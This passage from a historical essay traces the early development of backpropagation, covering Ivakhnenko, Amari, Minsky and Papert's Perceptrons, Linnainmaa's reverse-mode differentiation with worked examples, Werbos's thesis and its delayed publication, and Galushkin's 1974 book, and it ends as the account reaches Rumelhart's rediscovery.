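However, the program never changes a layer after fitting it, and it scores each unit by how well that unit predicts the final answer on its own. This method can fail when a unit is useful only as an intermediate step. Suppose the task is to decide whether an odd number of three switches are on. Knowing any two switches doesn't help predict the answer, because the third can always reverse it. If the training set contains all eight combinations, the best fit for every first-layer unit is a constant ½, so the second layer receives no information about the switches. Comparing the first two switches would have been a useful first step, but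 the program would have needed a signal from later layers to discover this.

In his annotated history, Schmidhuber credits Ivakhnenko and Lapa with the first working method for training deep networks, and cites a 1971 paper by Ivakhnenko that describes a network with eight layers, far more than Rosenblatt or Widrow managed. The evidence for a working deep network as early as 1965 is less direct and relies more on Schmidhuber's account. "Deep learning" is a later description of what Ivakhnenko regarded as a way of modelling complex systems.

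### Amari's stochastic gradient descent

Shun'ichi Amari, then at Kyushu University in Japan, came closer to the way networks are trained today. *A Theory of Adaptive Pattern Classifiers* (Amari, 1967) analysed procedures that correct a classifier's weights as examples arrive. In this approach, now called stochastic gradient descent, each correction follows the gradient for a single example. One correction may go in the wrong direction, but over many examples the corrections follow the gradient of the average error.

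This rule can train any network whose error changes smoothly with the weights, including one with smooth hidden units. However, the abstract of the 1967 paper describes procedures for linear classifiers, and the convergence result assumes that the average error has a single minimum, which is generally not true of networks with hidden units. The broader description came later, in *Backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent method* (Amari, 1993), which refers to an old paper that had proposed the method "for general multilayer networks".

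Schmidhuber's history also describes a computer experiment in which Amari's student Saito trained a five-layer network with two modifiable layers to separate classes that no single threshold unit could separate. Amari described the experiment in a Japanese book in 1968, but most readers outside Japan know of it only from accounts written decades later.

Amari therefore has a strong claim to having proposed training hidden units by gradient descent, and probably to an early test of the idea. Schmidhuber credits Linnainmaa with a separate achievement, an efficient backward pass, in 1970. Saito's network was small enough that a slower way of calculating the gradient would have been good enough.

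### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks with one trainable layer. The best-known example of what such a network cannot do is exclusive-or, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that one threshold unit could do it with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ:

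- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so θ is greater than 0.
- With only one input on, the unit must fire, so w₁ and w₂ are each at least θ.
- With both inputs on, the total is w₁ + w₂. This is at least 2θ and therefore more than θ, so the unit fires when it should stay off.

A single-layer network cannot compute exclusive-or with any choice of weights, but adding one hidden unit solves the problem. Each input has a weight of 1 to the output. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 to the output cancels theirs. Researchers knew this by 1961. Olazaran cites a review from that year in which J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show the limits of a single layer, and added that nobody had found a general way to train intermediate layers.

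Rosenblatt's perceptron could solve exclusive-or if its fixed first layer happened to contain a suitable hidden unit. Minsky and Papert therefore studied how many points of an image a hidden unit had to be connected to for the perceptron to solve a given problem. They showed that a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one hidden unit is connected to every point. For determining whether a figure is all in one piece, some hidden unit needs a number of connections that grows without limit as the image gets larger.

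There is a simple proof that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is connected if each hidden unit takes input from only a small area. It uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces, so the ends act like the two inputs of exclusive-or. No hidden unit takes input from both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the output's total add up. If each change alone raises the total enough for the perceptron to output "connected", both together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "connected" again.

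These results apply to networks with a fixed first layer. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about training several layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that perceptron researchers had only ever regarded the simple perceptron as a first step. He also remarked that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This was a fair point about perceptrons as brain models, but it did not provide a way to train hidden units.

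### Whether the book stopped research

In 1981 Minsky told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, but that "our book put a stop to those". This is doubtful, because Widrow's group had turned to adaptive filters by the mid-1960s and the Stanford Research Institute group had switched to robotics around 1966, when its money was running out. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Rosenblatt continued to work on perceptrons until his death in 1971.

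The arguments in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) were older than the book. Minsky had debated Rosenblatt at conferences since around 1960, and began working with Papert on the limits of perceptrons soon after Papert arrived at MIT in 1963. Papert later acknowledged that they wanted to stop money and effort from going into misleading uses of such networks. Their criticism could therefore have influenced funders and researchers years before the book appeared.

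In the 1991 thesis, Olazaran treats the book as the final push in a controversy already going against neural networks. The theorems about one trainable layer could have been used to argue for studying more layers. People instead took them as a judgment against neural networks in general, because the rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols, had better computers and the support of major funders. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading became the official history because it helped to legitimize symbolic artificial intelligence. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, also distrusted the usual story, calling it "a romantic story" with fairytale resonances.

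Olazaran explains well how a narrow result acquired such a broad meaning, but gives less weight to technical failure. This is because the thesis, on principle, does not attribute the outcome of a scientific dispute to the winning side's technical superiority. Yet Olazaran's own interviews suggest that failure mattered a great deal. Widrow said he left the field because of the lack of success with multilayer networks, and Nilsson recalled making little progress on the same problem. Both supported neural networks and knew independently of Minsky and Papert that training was not working.

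Minsky and Papert's book had less effect outside the United States. Schmidhuber argues that research on deep networks continued, and that Ivakhnenko and Lapa had solved the problem the book discussed four years before it appeared. Their work did show that "sterile" was too strong a word for networks with many layers, although their method could not train a hidden unit according to its effect on later ones. In Japan, Amari continued to work on the theory of neural networks, and Kunihiko Fukushima of the broadcaster NHK published a multilayer network for vision in 1969.

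American researchers did not build on this work. Language cannot be the main reason, because Amari's 1967 paper, Fukushima's 1969 paper and Ivakhnenko's 1971 paper all appeared in English in American engineering journals. But by the end of 1971, two of the three main American groups had left the field, and Rosenblatt, who led the third, had died.

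## Rounding errors and the reverse mode of differentiation, 1970

Seppo Linnainmaa arrived at the backward calculation through the study of computer arithmetic, which had no obvious connection with learning machines. In 1967 Linnainmaa enrolled in the first computer science class at the University of Helsinki. Anyone there with a large calculation had to take it to an IBM machine in Copenhagen, and each manufacturer's computers did arithmetic differently. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa says that the idea came on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park in 1970. It appeared that same year in Linnainmaa's master's thesis, written in Finnish.

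### How small errors add up

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so it has to round most results. If it keeps four digits, it stores 1/3 as 0.3333, which is too low by about 0.00003. If a program then subtracts 0.333 and multiplies the difference by 1,000, it gets 0.3 instead of 0.3333. These steps make the original error 1,000 times larger, though other steps might have shrunk it almost to nothing.

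Linnainmaa (1976), in *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error*, distinguished the local error, which arises when the computer rounds one number, from the accumulated error of the final result. If the local errors are small,

accumulated error ≈ c₁ × e₁ + c₂ × e₂ + … + cₙ × eₙ

where e₁ to eₙ are the local errors in all the numbers that the calculation involves, including its inputs. Each coefficient c is the rate at which the final result changes as that number changes. For the stored value of 1/3 in the example, it is 1,000. The formula leaves out products of several errors, which are usually tiny.

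To use the formula, Linnainmaa needed the derivative of the result with respect to every number in the calculation. Someone who only wants to improve the inputs, such as a control engineer, has no direct use for the derivatives of the intermediate values, but can use them to compute the input derivatives efficiently.

### Two ways through a small graph

Linnainmaa drew a calculation as a graph, with a point for each number and an arrow from that number to every later one that uses it directly. Griewank's history borrows a small example from the 1976 paper, with two inputs, x and y, and three steps:

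a = x + y

b = a ÷ y

r = a − b

If x is 6 and y is 2, then a is 8, b is 4 and the result r is 4. Each arrow has a rate, which is how fast the later number changes as the earlier one changes. The arrow from a to b has a rate of 0.5, because the program divides a by 2. The arrow from y to b has a rate of −2, which is negative because a larger divisor gives a smaller quotient. The arrow from b to r has a rate of −1, and the other three have a rate of 1.

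One can find the rates for the inputs by tracing every route to the result and multiplying the rates along it.

| Route | Product of the rates | Value | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to a to r | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x to a to b to r | 1 × 0.5 × (−1) | −0.5 | 2 |
| y to a to r | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y to a to b to r | 1 × 0.5 × (−1) | −0.5 | 2 |
| y to b to r | −2 × (−1) | 2 | 1 |

Adding up the routes from each input gives 0.5 for x and 2.5 for y, after seven multiplications. This count includes multiplications by 1, because the rates that equal 1 here could differ in another calculation.

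The backward method starts from the result, whose rate with respect to itself is 1, and goes through the numbers in reverse order. For each number, it multiplies the rate of every outgoing arrow by the rate already found for the number that arrow points to, then adds up the products.

| Number | Calculation | Rate | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | −1 | 0 |
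| a | 1 + 0.5 × (−1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| y | 1 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−1) | 2.5 | 2 |
| x | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The backward method gives the same answers with only four multiplications, not counting those by the starting value. Both inputs affect the result through a, and the backward method combines the two routes from a to r only once. The saving is small here, but it can become very large as the calculation gets deeper, as it did for the network with ten hidden layers.

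The second table also gives the coefficients for the rounding errors. If each of the five numbers might be wrong by 0.01, the result could be wrong by about 0.055, and y accounts for nearly half of that. Linnainmaa suggested using the coefficients to find the most critical steps of a calculation, which is a form of credit assignment. In a neural network, the weights are inputs to the calculation and the network's error is its result, so the coefficients for the intermediate values include the error signals of the hidden units. Mathematicians call these coefficients adjoints or impact factors, and Paul Werbos called them "ordered derivatives".

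### A program that remembers its steps

Linnainmaa's procedure saves five numbers for each operation while the original calculation runs: the memory locations of the result and its two inputs, and the two rates. It then reads these records in reverse order. At each one, it multiplies the result's coefficient by each rate and adds the product to a running total for the corresponding input.

This works for any sequence of basic arithmetic operations. Intermediate values can skip steps or feed several later ones, as a and y do in the example. The program spends no time on connections that do not exist, unlike the early control methods with their complete tables.

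Linnainmaa also described cases in which a forward calculation is enough. A program can track the effect of one local error by updating it at every step, which takes little extra memory. It can compute the expected total error in the same way, because this is a weighted sum of the coefficients. But the variance of the total error, which measures how widely it is likely to spread, depends on the square of each coefficient. The program then needs the individual value of every coefficient, and a backward calculation finds them all in one pass.

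### The cost of a gradient

If a calculation has one result, finding its gradient takes at most a small constant multiple of the work of the calculation itself, however many inputs there are. Each operation adds only a limited amount of work on the way back. For example, multiplying a by b takes one multiplication. On the way back, the program multiplies the coefficient of the product by b to get the contribution for a, and by a to get the contribution for b, which makes three multiplications in all. Additions and subtractions require none, so a calculation that uses only these three operations needs at most three times as many multiplications when the program also finds the gradient.

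The exact factor depends on what one counts. In the Soviet Union, *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Derivatives and Extremal Problems*, by Kim, Nesterov and colleagues (1984), proved a general bound that does not depend on the number of inputs. For calculations that use the four basic arithmetic operations, the bound is five times the original number of operations. In 1982 Philip Wolfe, an expert on optimization, called it a "common misconception" that computing a gradient for n variables takes n + 1 times as much work as computing the function. In the same passage, which Griewank quotes, Wolfe wrote that the ratio was usually about 1.5 in practice if the programmer reused quantities shared by the function and its gradient.

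Linnainmaa's own test was much slower. It used an Algol program on a Burroughs B6700 computer and a polynomial of degree 1,000 with random coefficients. Finding all the error coefficients made the calculation take about 20 times as long. Linnainmaa attributed this to bookkeeping rather than arithmetic, and thought a lower-level language might halve the ratio. Even a factor of 20 compares well with changing each of the roughly 3,000 numbers in the calculation in turn, which would take about 3,000 reruns, although many could start partway through.

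### The price in memory

The backward pass uses the forward calculation's intermediate values in reverse order. The simplest approach is to store them all, but the memory required then grows with the length of the calculation. Evaluating the polynomial takes 2,000 additions and multiplications, for which Linnainmaa's program had to save at least 10,000 numbers. It could keep them in external storage if it could read them back in reverse.

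Linnainmaa looked for ways to shrink the graph during the calculation when one needs only a summary of the coefficients, such as the variance. This worked very well for the polynomial, where only two points had to remain besides the inputs. For Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving systems of equations, it only roughly halved the storage. Linnainmaa concluded in the 1976 paper that the method is efficient enough for testing the reliability of numerical procedures, but hardly worth using in routine calculations, mainly because of the storage it requires.

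Another remedy is to save only some of the values and recompute the rest. If a calculation has 10,000 steps and each depends only on the one before, a program can save every hundredth value. On the way back, it recalculates one stretch of 100 steps at a time. It then holds about 200 values at once instead of 10,000, but has to do roughly one extra forward run. Griewank credits this method, now called checkpointing, to the computer scientist Charles Bennett and to the chemical engineer G. M. Ostrovskii and colleagues, all in the early 1970s.

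### Why many outputs cost more

The small amount of computation covers only one output. A calculation with 1,000 outputs needs 1,000 sets of coefficients, because a change in an intermediate value may affect each output differently.

Griewank uses an example to show that no method can avoid this in general. A function multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by its own constant, adds up the products and takes the sine of the total. It then multiplies that sine by 1,000 different constants to get 1,000 outputs. This takes about 2,000 multiplications. But the table of derivatives has an entry for every combination of input and output, a million in all, and the entries are usually all different. Just writing them down takes far more work than the original calculation.

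Training a neural network avoids this extra computation because it combines all the network's outputs into a single error. The difficulty returns with second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. A gradient has one component for each weight, so calculating the full table of second derivatives takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues showed that it still takes little computation to find how the gradient changes when all the inputs move together in one chosen direction.

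### The other discoverers

Ostrovskii may have preceded Linnainmaa. According to Griewank, Ostrovskii discovered the reverse mode and used it in models of chemical processes about five years earlier, around 1965. In 1971, Ostrovskii, Wolin and Borisow published a three-page article in the journal of a technical college for chemistry, in German, whose title translates as "On the calculation of derivatives". Ostrovskii and Wolin continued to work on the subject and published *Automatic computation of derivatives with the use of the multilevel differentiating technique* in English in 1985, with their names spelled Ostrovsky and Volin.

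Hachtel, Brayton and Gustavson wanted to improve the design of electronic circuits whose behaviour changes over time. They started from the costate equation and divided time into steps, so their approach was close to that of the control engineers. Griewank places this work in the 1960s but cites a paper from 1971.

Bert Speelpenning arrived at the reverse mode through compiler optimization, the methods for translating programs into faster code, while trying to automate the work of programmers. Bill Gear, an expert on differential equations at the University of Illinois, had asked for a program that would write efficient code for tables of derivatives. Speelpenning's work led to his doctoral thesis, *Compiling Fast Partial Derivatives of Functions Given by Algorithms* (Speelpenning, 1980). A user of such a system needs to write only the program for the original function.

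Walter Baur and Volker Strassen, who studied how many arithmetic operations a problem requires, published the method in 1983 for functions computed with additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Many computer scientists know it by their names. Kim and his co-authors followed a year later with their general bound. They also noted that the intermediate derivatives show how an error in one operation affects the result, which was Linnainmaa's original purpose.

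Griewank himself rediscovered the reverse mode in 1987, 17 years after Linnainmaa's thesis, while trying to answer a challenge from Jorge Moré, a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Moré had asked for a function whose gradient was bound to take much more computation than its value.

Trefethen's *Who invented the great numerical algorithms?* lists Linnainmaa, Speelpenning, and Baur and Strassen among the many predecessors of modern automatic differentiation, and describes Griewank as a central figure in its rebirth. The list starts with work from 1959 and 1964, but these dates do not establish who found the reverse mode, because automatic differentiation can also work forward, as R. E. Wengert's 1964 program did.

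### Who was first, and who noticed

Whether Ostrovskii or Linnainmaa was first to the reverse mode as a general procedure depends on what counts as being first. Ostrovskii has the earliest reported use, but Griewank described it more than 40 years later and cites nothing older than the 1971 article by Ostrovskii and colleagues. Linnainmaa's master's thesis is a year older than that article, but it was in Finnish, which few numerical analysts outside Finland could read, and some of its results appeared in English only in 1976. If only journal articles count, Ostrovskii and colleagues were five years ahead.

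The two claims may also differ in scope. Griewank mentions only certain process models in connection with Ostrovskii, whereas Linnainmaa's procedure covers any sequence of basic operations. On the dated evidence, Linnainmaa has the better claim to the general method, though Ostrovskii could plausibly have used it first. Kelley and Bryson had published the stage-by-stage version a decade earlier.

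Linnainmaa's work had very little influence at the time. Griewank reports that there was "little resonance" until he telephoned from Argonne in the late 1980s. One reason was that Linnainmaa had not promoted the procedure as a way to calculate gradients with little computation, and researchers working on optimization had little reason to read a paper on rounding errors. The 1976 paper cites six works, all on numerical analysis and three of them by Linnainmaa. Neither it nor the thesis mentions neural networks.

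A few years after the paper appeared, Linnainmaa became interested mainly in artificial intelligence, specifically in simulating and optimizing transport systems. The people who first trained neural networks with backpropagation are not known to have used Linnainmaa's thesis. Its author's place in the history of neural networks comes from later recognition, much of it due to Schmidhuber's campaign for credit.

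## Paul Werbos's thesis and its long road to print, 1971 to 1982

Linnainmaa had a general backward calculation but did not connect it with neural networks. Paul Werbos, a graduate student at Harvard, wanted to train neural networks from the start, and says he knew how by 1971 or 1972. His doctoral thesis, *Beyond Regression* (Werbos, 1974), contains the calculation but is mainly about political forecasting. His paper applying it to neural networks did not appear until 1982.

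Most of what we know about the delay comes from an interview Werbos gave in 1993, some twenty years after the main events. The thesis confirms a few details, and two of the people he approached have since given short accounts of their own.

### Freud's psychic energy

Werbos wanted a mathematical model of human intelligence. He first considered Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. He concluded that it only measured correlations and would fail when many variables acted at once, so he turned instead to an idea from Sigmund Freud.

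As Werbos summarizes Freud's theory, a person who learns that A causes B forms a link from A to B. If B then acquires an emotional charge, some charge flows back to A. Freud called this flow psychic energy, and it is proportional to the charge on B and the strength of the link. Someone bitten by a dog behind a certain gate may come to fear the gate, and will fear it more if the bite was bad or the dog was always there.

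Werbos treated Freud's charge as a derivative. If the charge on B is the rate at which the outcome changes with B, and the strength of the link from A to B is the rate at which B changes with A, the chain rule multiplies the two to give the charge passed back to A. Backpropagation does the same when it multiplies a unit's error signal by the weight on an incoming connection. Freud had no such calculation, and the comparison with energy is loose because a unit need not divide a fixed amount of charge among the units that feed it.

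The scheme needs units whose output changes gradually with their input. Werbos says that in a 1968 article he discussed expressing Freud's ideas in mathematics and criticized the standard model neuron for allowing only the values 0 and 1. The preface to his thesis does not mention Freud, but it supports the order of events he gives. There he traces the method to questions about intelligence that he began asking in a 1960s programme for high-school students, and adds that the idea "was applied only later to formal statistics".

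### The rejections

In about 1971, Werbos's quantum physics project for a computer course at Harvard failed, and he offered to replace it with a method for training multilayer perceptrons. Yu-Chi Ho, who had written the control textbook containing the costate method with Bryson, told him it was too late to change projects and that he would have to prove some theorems first. Werbos was amused when people later credited backpropagation to Bryson and Ho.

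He then took a fuller version to his thesis committee. This version included a "critic", a component that estimates how well things will turn out, and passed derivatives back from the critic to the rest of the system. The committee told him to find an established scientist to support the work and suggested three.

Stephen Grossberg, who worked on mathematical models of the brain, told Werbos that the work was either wrong or already done. Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, objected to the idea that brains have purposes. Werbos showed Marvin Minsky recordings of nerve cells firing in volleys, and argued that the strength of a volley could vary smoothly even though each spike was all or nothing. Minsky replied that biologists regarded the neuron as a device that gives 1 or 0, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who disagreed with them.

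Minsky had also lost faith in learning machines after building one that failed. According to Werbos, the machine estimated derivatives one at a time by changing a setting and watching the result, a slow method that backpropagation avoids.

Minsky confirmed part of this when he told Olazaran, "I know that Werbos thought of that idea." He called it trivial and said he had not considered it practical, because training was slow and could get stuck in a local minimum. His remarks do not show when he heard of the idea, and his objection differs from the one Werbos remembered.

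Werbos next wrote a short paper on training multilayer perceptrons whose units had a response made of straight-line segments instead of a sigmoid. The committee, which had found his earlier theory of the mind unconvincing, agreed that this method would work, but thought a modest application of the chain rule was too simple for a Harvard doctorate.

By then his funding had ended. Werbos recalls sharing a room in a Boston slum and living on soybean soup and chicken-neck soup. In the preface, he refers only to "rather complex" personal and financial conditions, and thanks a man whose ideas about the stock market had paid for much of the work.

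The chairman of applied mathematics, D. G. M. Anderson, finally told Werbos to write about something else. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the committee, had a theory of nationalism that, Werbos says, ten graduate students had failed to fit to data. Deutsch became his supervisor. The faculty who turned down his earlier topic also helped him. In the preface, Werbos thanks Anderson and two other professors for helping to present the mathematics more clearly in 1973.

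### Direct and total effects

Deutsch wanted to predict how quickly minorities would assimilate, for example by adopting the majority's language. In a simple model that he had devised with the economist Robert Solow, a fixed fraction of the unassimilated population assimilates each year. Werbos thought that a tiny minority would be under more pressure than a large one. If A is the assimilated population and U the unassimilated one, the majority's dominance is

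D = (A − U) ÷ (A + U)

and the fraction that assimilates could be c × Dᵖ, with constants c and p that the data must determine. Because p is an exponent, ordinary regression cannot find it. Gradient descent can, but it needs derivatives. One widely used statistics package required social scientists to work these out by hand and program them. Software could also estimate them by changing one constant at a time, at a cost that grew with the number of constants.

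Werbos solved the problem by breaking the formula into a list of simple operations, each of which uses only values from earlier in the list. He then defined a new kind of derivative for such lists. Suppose that a government builds h houses, which need c = 2h tonnes of cement, and that the programme creates j = 3h + 4c jobs. The ordinary partial derivative of j with respect to h holds the amount of cement constant, so it is 3, the direct effect of one more house. But the house also needs two more tonnes of cement, which create eight more jobs, so the total effect, which the new derivative measures, is 11.

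The ordered derivative is this total effect. It holds earlier values constant and lets later ones respond. Werbos numbered the values x₁ to xₙ, wrote fₖ for the formula that gives xₖ, and marked ordered derivatives with a plus sign:

∂⁺xₙ/∂xᵢ = sum over k from i + 1 to n of (∂⁺xₙ/∂xₖ) × (∂fₖ/∂xᵢ)

The first factor is the total effect of a later value on the result, and the second is the direct effect of xᵢ on that later value. The calculation starts at the end of the list, where the derivative of the result with respect to itself is 1. In the example, the ordered derivative is 1 × 4 = 4 for cement and 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11 for houses. Werbos proved by induction that the formula works for a list of any length.

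The difference matters in the assimilation model too. Suppose A is 3 million, U is 1 million, c is 0.4 and p is 2. Dominance is then 0.5, and 100,000 people assimilate. If another 1,000 unassimilated people arrive, the larger pool by itself adds 100. But the majority also becomes slightly less dominant, which subtracts 150, so about 50 fewer people assimilate. In the list of operations, U directly affects three later values: the difference A − U, the sum A + U and the product of U and Dᵖ. The backward pass adds up U's effects through all three.

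The same pass gives the derivatives for c, p and any other constants. Werbos called the method "dynamic feedback".

This is the reverse mode that Linnainmaa had described four years earlier. Nothing suggests that Werbos knew of Linnainmaa, whose name does not appear in the notes to the chapter. The notes cite Bryson and Ho's textbook, for its account of a filtering method, and a book on control by Jacobson and Mayne. Werbos described the gradient methods in Jacobson and Mayne's book as "very similar to ours", but thought his method was better at handling complicated models and effects over several time periods. So he knew at least some of the control literature by 1974, although this does not show that he got the idea from it.

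### Going backward through time

One example in the thesis concerns household spending. Some economists thought that people spend in proportion to their "permanent income", a long-run average that they revise a little each year as their actual income changes. Nobody measures permanent income, so the data contain no correct value for it, just as training data contain no correct value for a hidden unit.

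Each year's permanent income depends on the year before, so Werbos put four years into a single list of 38 lines. The backward pass starts with the total error and works back to the first year. It adds up each constant's contributions from every year in which the model uses it. Engineers now use the same procedure, known as backpropagation through time, to train recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier values back in.

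Gradient descent converged poorly in Werbos's early trials, but it improved when he gave each constant its own learning rate. He also suggested raising a constant's learning rate while the constant kept moving in one direction, and lowering it if the constant swung back and forth.

### What the forecasts showed

Werbos tested the political models on data from more than a dozen countries. He measured assimilation by language, religion or ethnicity. A related model predicted "mobilization", which he measured by the share of people who lived in cities or could read.

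In Werbos's best results, the average error in the assimilated share of the population over periods of around thirty years was below 2 percentage points in about four-fifths of the cases. The worst case was Argentina, with an error of 6.21 points. Most of these results were not true forecasts, because Werbos averaged the errors over all the years with data, including those he had used to choose the constants.

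These results came from what Werbos called the "robust" method, not from dynamic feedback. The robust method chose constants that predicted well over long periods, and he ran it with special programs that exploited the models' simplicity. He used dynamic feedback to fit ARMA models, which allow for random measurement errors. On simulated data, the ARMA models made about half as much error as regression in estimating a known constant. On the real political data, their long-term predictions were only about 10 per cent better, while the robust method cut the errors roughly in half.

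The thesis therefore reports a working use of backpropagation on real data. It does not show that backpropagation solved Deutsch's forecasting problem, though people sometimes say it did.

### Neural networks in the thesis

In the thesis's chapter on dynamic feedback, Werbos works through lists of operations for assimilation, household spending, random errors and the US economy, but not for a neural network. So it is too strong to call the thesis the first description of how to train neural networks by backpropagation, as some accounts do. Werbos does mention in the chapter that some computer systems include "functions corresponding to model neurons" among their basic operations. His method works for any list of differentiable operations, so a reader could have listed such neurons and trained them. He also suggests that the method could help people understand how brains process information.

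The closest thing to a neural network in that chapter is a proposal for "pattern analysis". Werbos wanted to describe complicated data using unmeasured underlying variables. One group of functions would calculate these variables from the data, and another would reconstruct the data from them. Dynamic feedback would supply the derivatives for adjusting both. This resembles an autoencoder, a network that learns useful features by trying to reproduce its own input. But Werbos presented the method as a generalization of a statistical technique, and said that it still needed much theoretical work and testing.

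A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI revolution*, claims that Werbos worked through a two-layer sigmoid network in his thesis and demonstrated a training step. This is doubtful, because the thesis's contents pages and lists of tables and figures include no such example.

Schmidhuber more cautiously says that the thesis contains only preliminary thoughts about neural networks, and the text fits that description better. The thesis is good evidence that Werbos had an efficient and general backward pass by August 1974, and that he saw a connection with neurons and brains. The main evidence that he could already train multilayer perceptrons in 1971 or 1972 is his own memory.

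### Software, reports and a cluttered desk

Werbos's method was in use as software before it attracted readers. The Cambridge Project at MIT, which developed software for social scientists with Defense Department funding, included his ARMA program in its system. According to the thesis, researchers "from Hawaii to London" could use it. Programmers at MIT were still working on a version for any kind of model. Werbos regards the software manual he wrote with two colleagues as the first publication of backpropagation. He also remembers someone at a party telling him of a rumour that a person had found a way to calculate all the derivatives in a single pass.

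But people could use the program to fit a forecasting model without knowing how it calculated derivatives, or that the same procedure could train a neural network. The thesis did not make the connection to neural networks obvious either. In the spring of 1975, Werbos, by then an assistant professor of politics, took the thesis to Laveen Kanal, a pattern recognition expert at the same university. Kanal later recalled that Werbos spoke enthusiastically about its relevance to learning machines and lent him a copy, which soon disappeared under other papers. Kanal wondered whether he would have paid more attention if the title had mentioned training multilayer networks, or whether he had lost too much interest in neural networks for it to matter.

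Kanal's recollection is valuable because he had no claim of his own to defend. It confirms that Werbos was promoting the thesis as work on learning machines within a year of finishing it, eleven years before the *Nature* paper.

Werbos then worked on a model for forecasting conflicts around the world, which the Defense Department's research agency had funded. When he tested it on data from Latin America, it explained less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in conflict. Adjustments raised this only to about 5 per cent. He says that officials kept his report, which described backpropagation in detail, out of the department's document system. A 1978 journal article he co-wrote mentioned dynamic feedback and its possible use in artificial intelligence, but the appendix explaining the method was cut for lack of space.

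Something similar happened at the Department of Energy, where Werbos used the method to examine a model of the natural gas market. He says he found embarrassing flaws in it and did not get permission to publish until about 1986 or 1987. The dates fit, since a journal received the gas paper in August 1987 and published it the next year. In that paper, Werbos (1988) dated his formulation of backpropagation to 1968 to 1974 and complained that people were arguing about backpropagation while defining it differently.

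If his account is right, officials in both departments were worried about what he had found out about their models and had no objection to backpropagation, which happened to be in the same reports.

### The paper of 1982

In the late summer of 1981, Werbos presented *Applications of Advances in Nonlinear Sensitivity Analysis* at a conference on modelling and optimization in New York. The proceedings came out in 1982, so historians give both dates. Schmidhuber considers the paper the first description of efficient backpropagation applied specifically to neural networks. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he describes it as an extension of ideas in the thesis.

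The title would not have attracted many people interested in neural networks, since it refers to sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's results change with its inputs and constants. A summary for a podcast episode, *The Backpropagation method, Paul Werbos (1980)*, describes a broad paper on uses in economics, engineering and artificial intelligence, including a decision-making scheme that improves with experience.

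The paper gives Werbos a strong claim to having combined Amari's earlier proposal to train hidden units by gradient descent with Linnainmaa's efficient backward pass. Werbos only hints at this combination in his thesis. His influence is much less certain. Rumelhart, who rediscovered the method in 1982, later said that he had not known of Werbos's work. The thesis was not published commercially until twenty years after Werbos wrote it, when it appeared in *The Roots of Backpropagation* (1994). By then the method was already famous.

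### Galushkin's book

Alexander Galushkin, a Soviet engineer, may have published the application of backpropagation to neural networks eight years before Werbos did. The evidence comes from a LessWrong post about Galushkin's 1974 book, *Synthesis of Multi-Layer Pattern Recognition Systems*. According to the post, Galushkin started with a general measure of a classifier's expected error and used Lagrange multipliers to derive its gradient, first at the output and then layer by layer back through the hidden units. The derivation reportedly covers any number of layers and any continuous response function. The post also describes small worked examples with two and three layers of sigmoid units, and mentions papers on the same approach that Galushkin wrote with Vanyushin and Tyukhov in 1972 and 1973.

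If this description is accurate, the book contains backpropagation for neural networks and much more about training them than Werbos's thesis does. The description is plausible because control theorists had been deriving similar gradients with Lagrange multipliers for more than ten years.

However, the post lists only the book itself as a source. It cites no historian or mathematician who has checked the derivation, so it does not establish the claim. The post is also unreliable on other points. It says the term "backpropagation" first appeared in 1986, although Rosenblatt had used "back-propagating" for his own procedure in 1962, and its account of Werbos's thesis is doubtful.

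Its argument about dates is weak too. Galushkin's publisher sent the book to be printed on 28 February 1974, six months before Werbos submitted his thesis. Such a short gap makes independent discovery more likely, since Werbos would have had little time to find and use a new book in Russian. The post treats the February date as the date of publication and concludes that Werbos could not have made the discovery independently, though it acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that the work reached the West.

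To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the equations in the 1974 book and the earlier papers with the backward pass, and check whether Galushkin calculated each hidden unit's error signal once and reused it. The book's influence is easier to judge. The publisher printed 8,000 copies, all in Russian, and even according to the post, Western researchers remained effectively unaware of it.

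## The rediscovery by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1982 to 1986

Around the time Werbos's conference paper came out, David Rumelhart arrived at the same calculation at the University of California, San Diego. He was a cognitive psychologist who studied reading and language. Most later users learned backpropagation from the papers he wrote with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Those papers did not appear until 1985 and 1986, partly because neither Rumelhart nor Hinton thought much of the method at first.

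Most of what we know about the years in between comes from interviews the participants gave a decade or more later. Anderson and Rosenfeld (1993) interviewed Rumelhart in March 1993 for *Interview with David E. Rumelhart*, and Hinton and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski gave interviews for the same oral history. No publication from 1982 confirms the date of the discovery. Hinton has placed it in 1981, in the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, and in early 1982, in DeepLearning.ai's *Geoffrey Hinton interview*. Both times he gave Rumelhart the main credit for the idea and said that he and Williams had helped develop it.

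### From the delta rule to smooth hidden units

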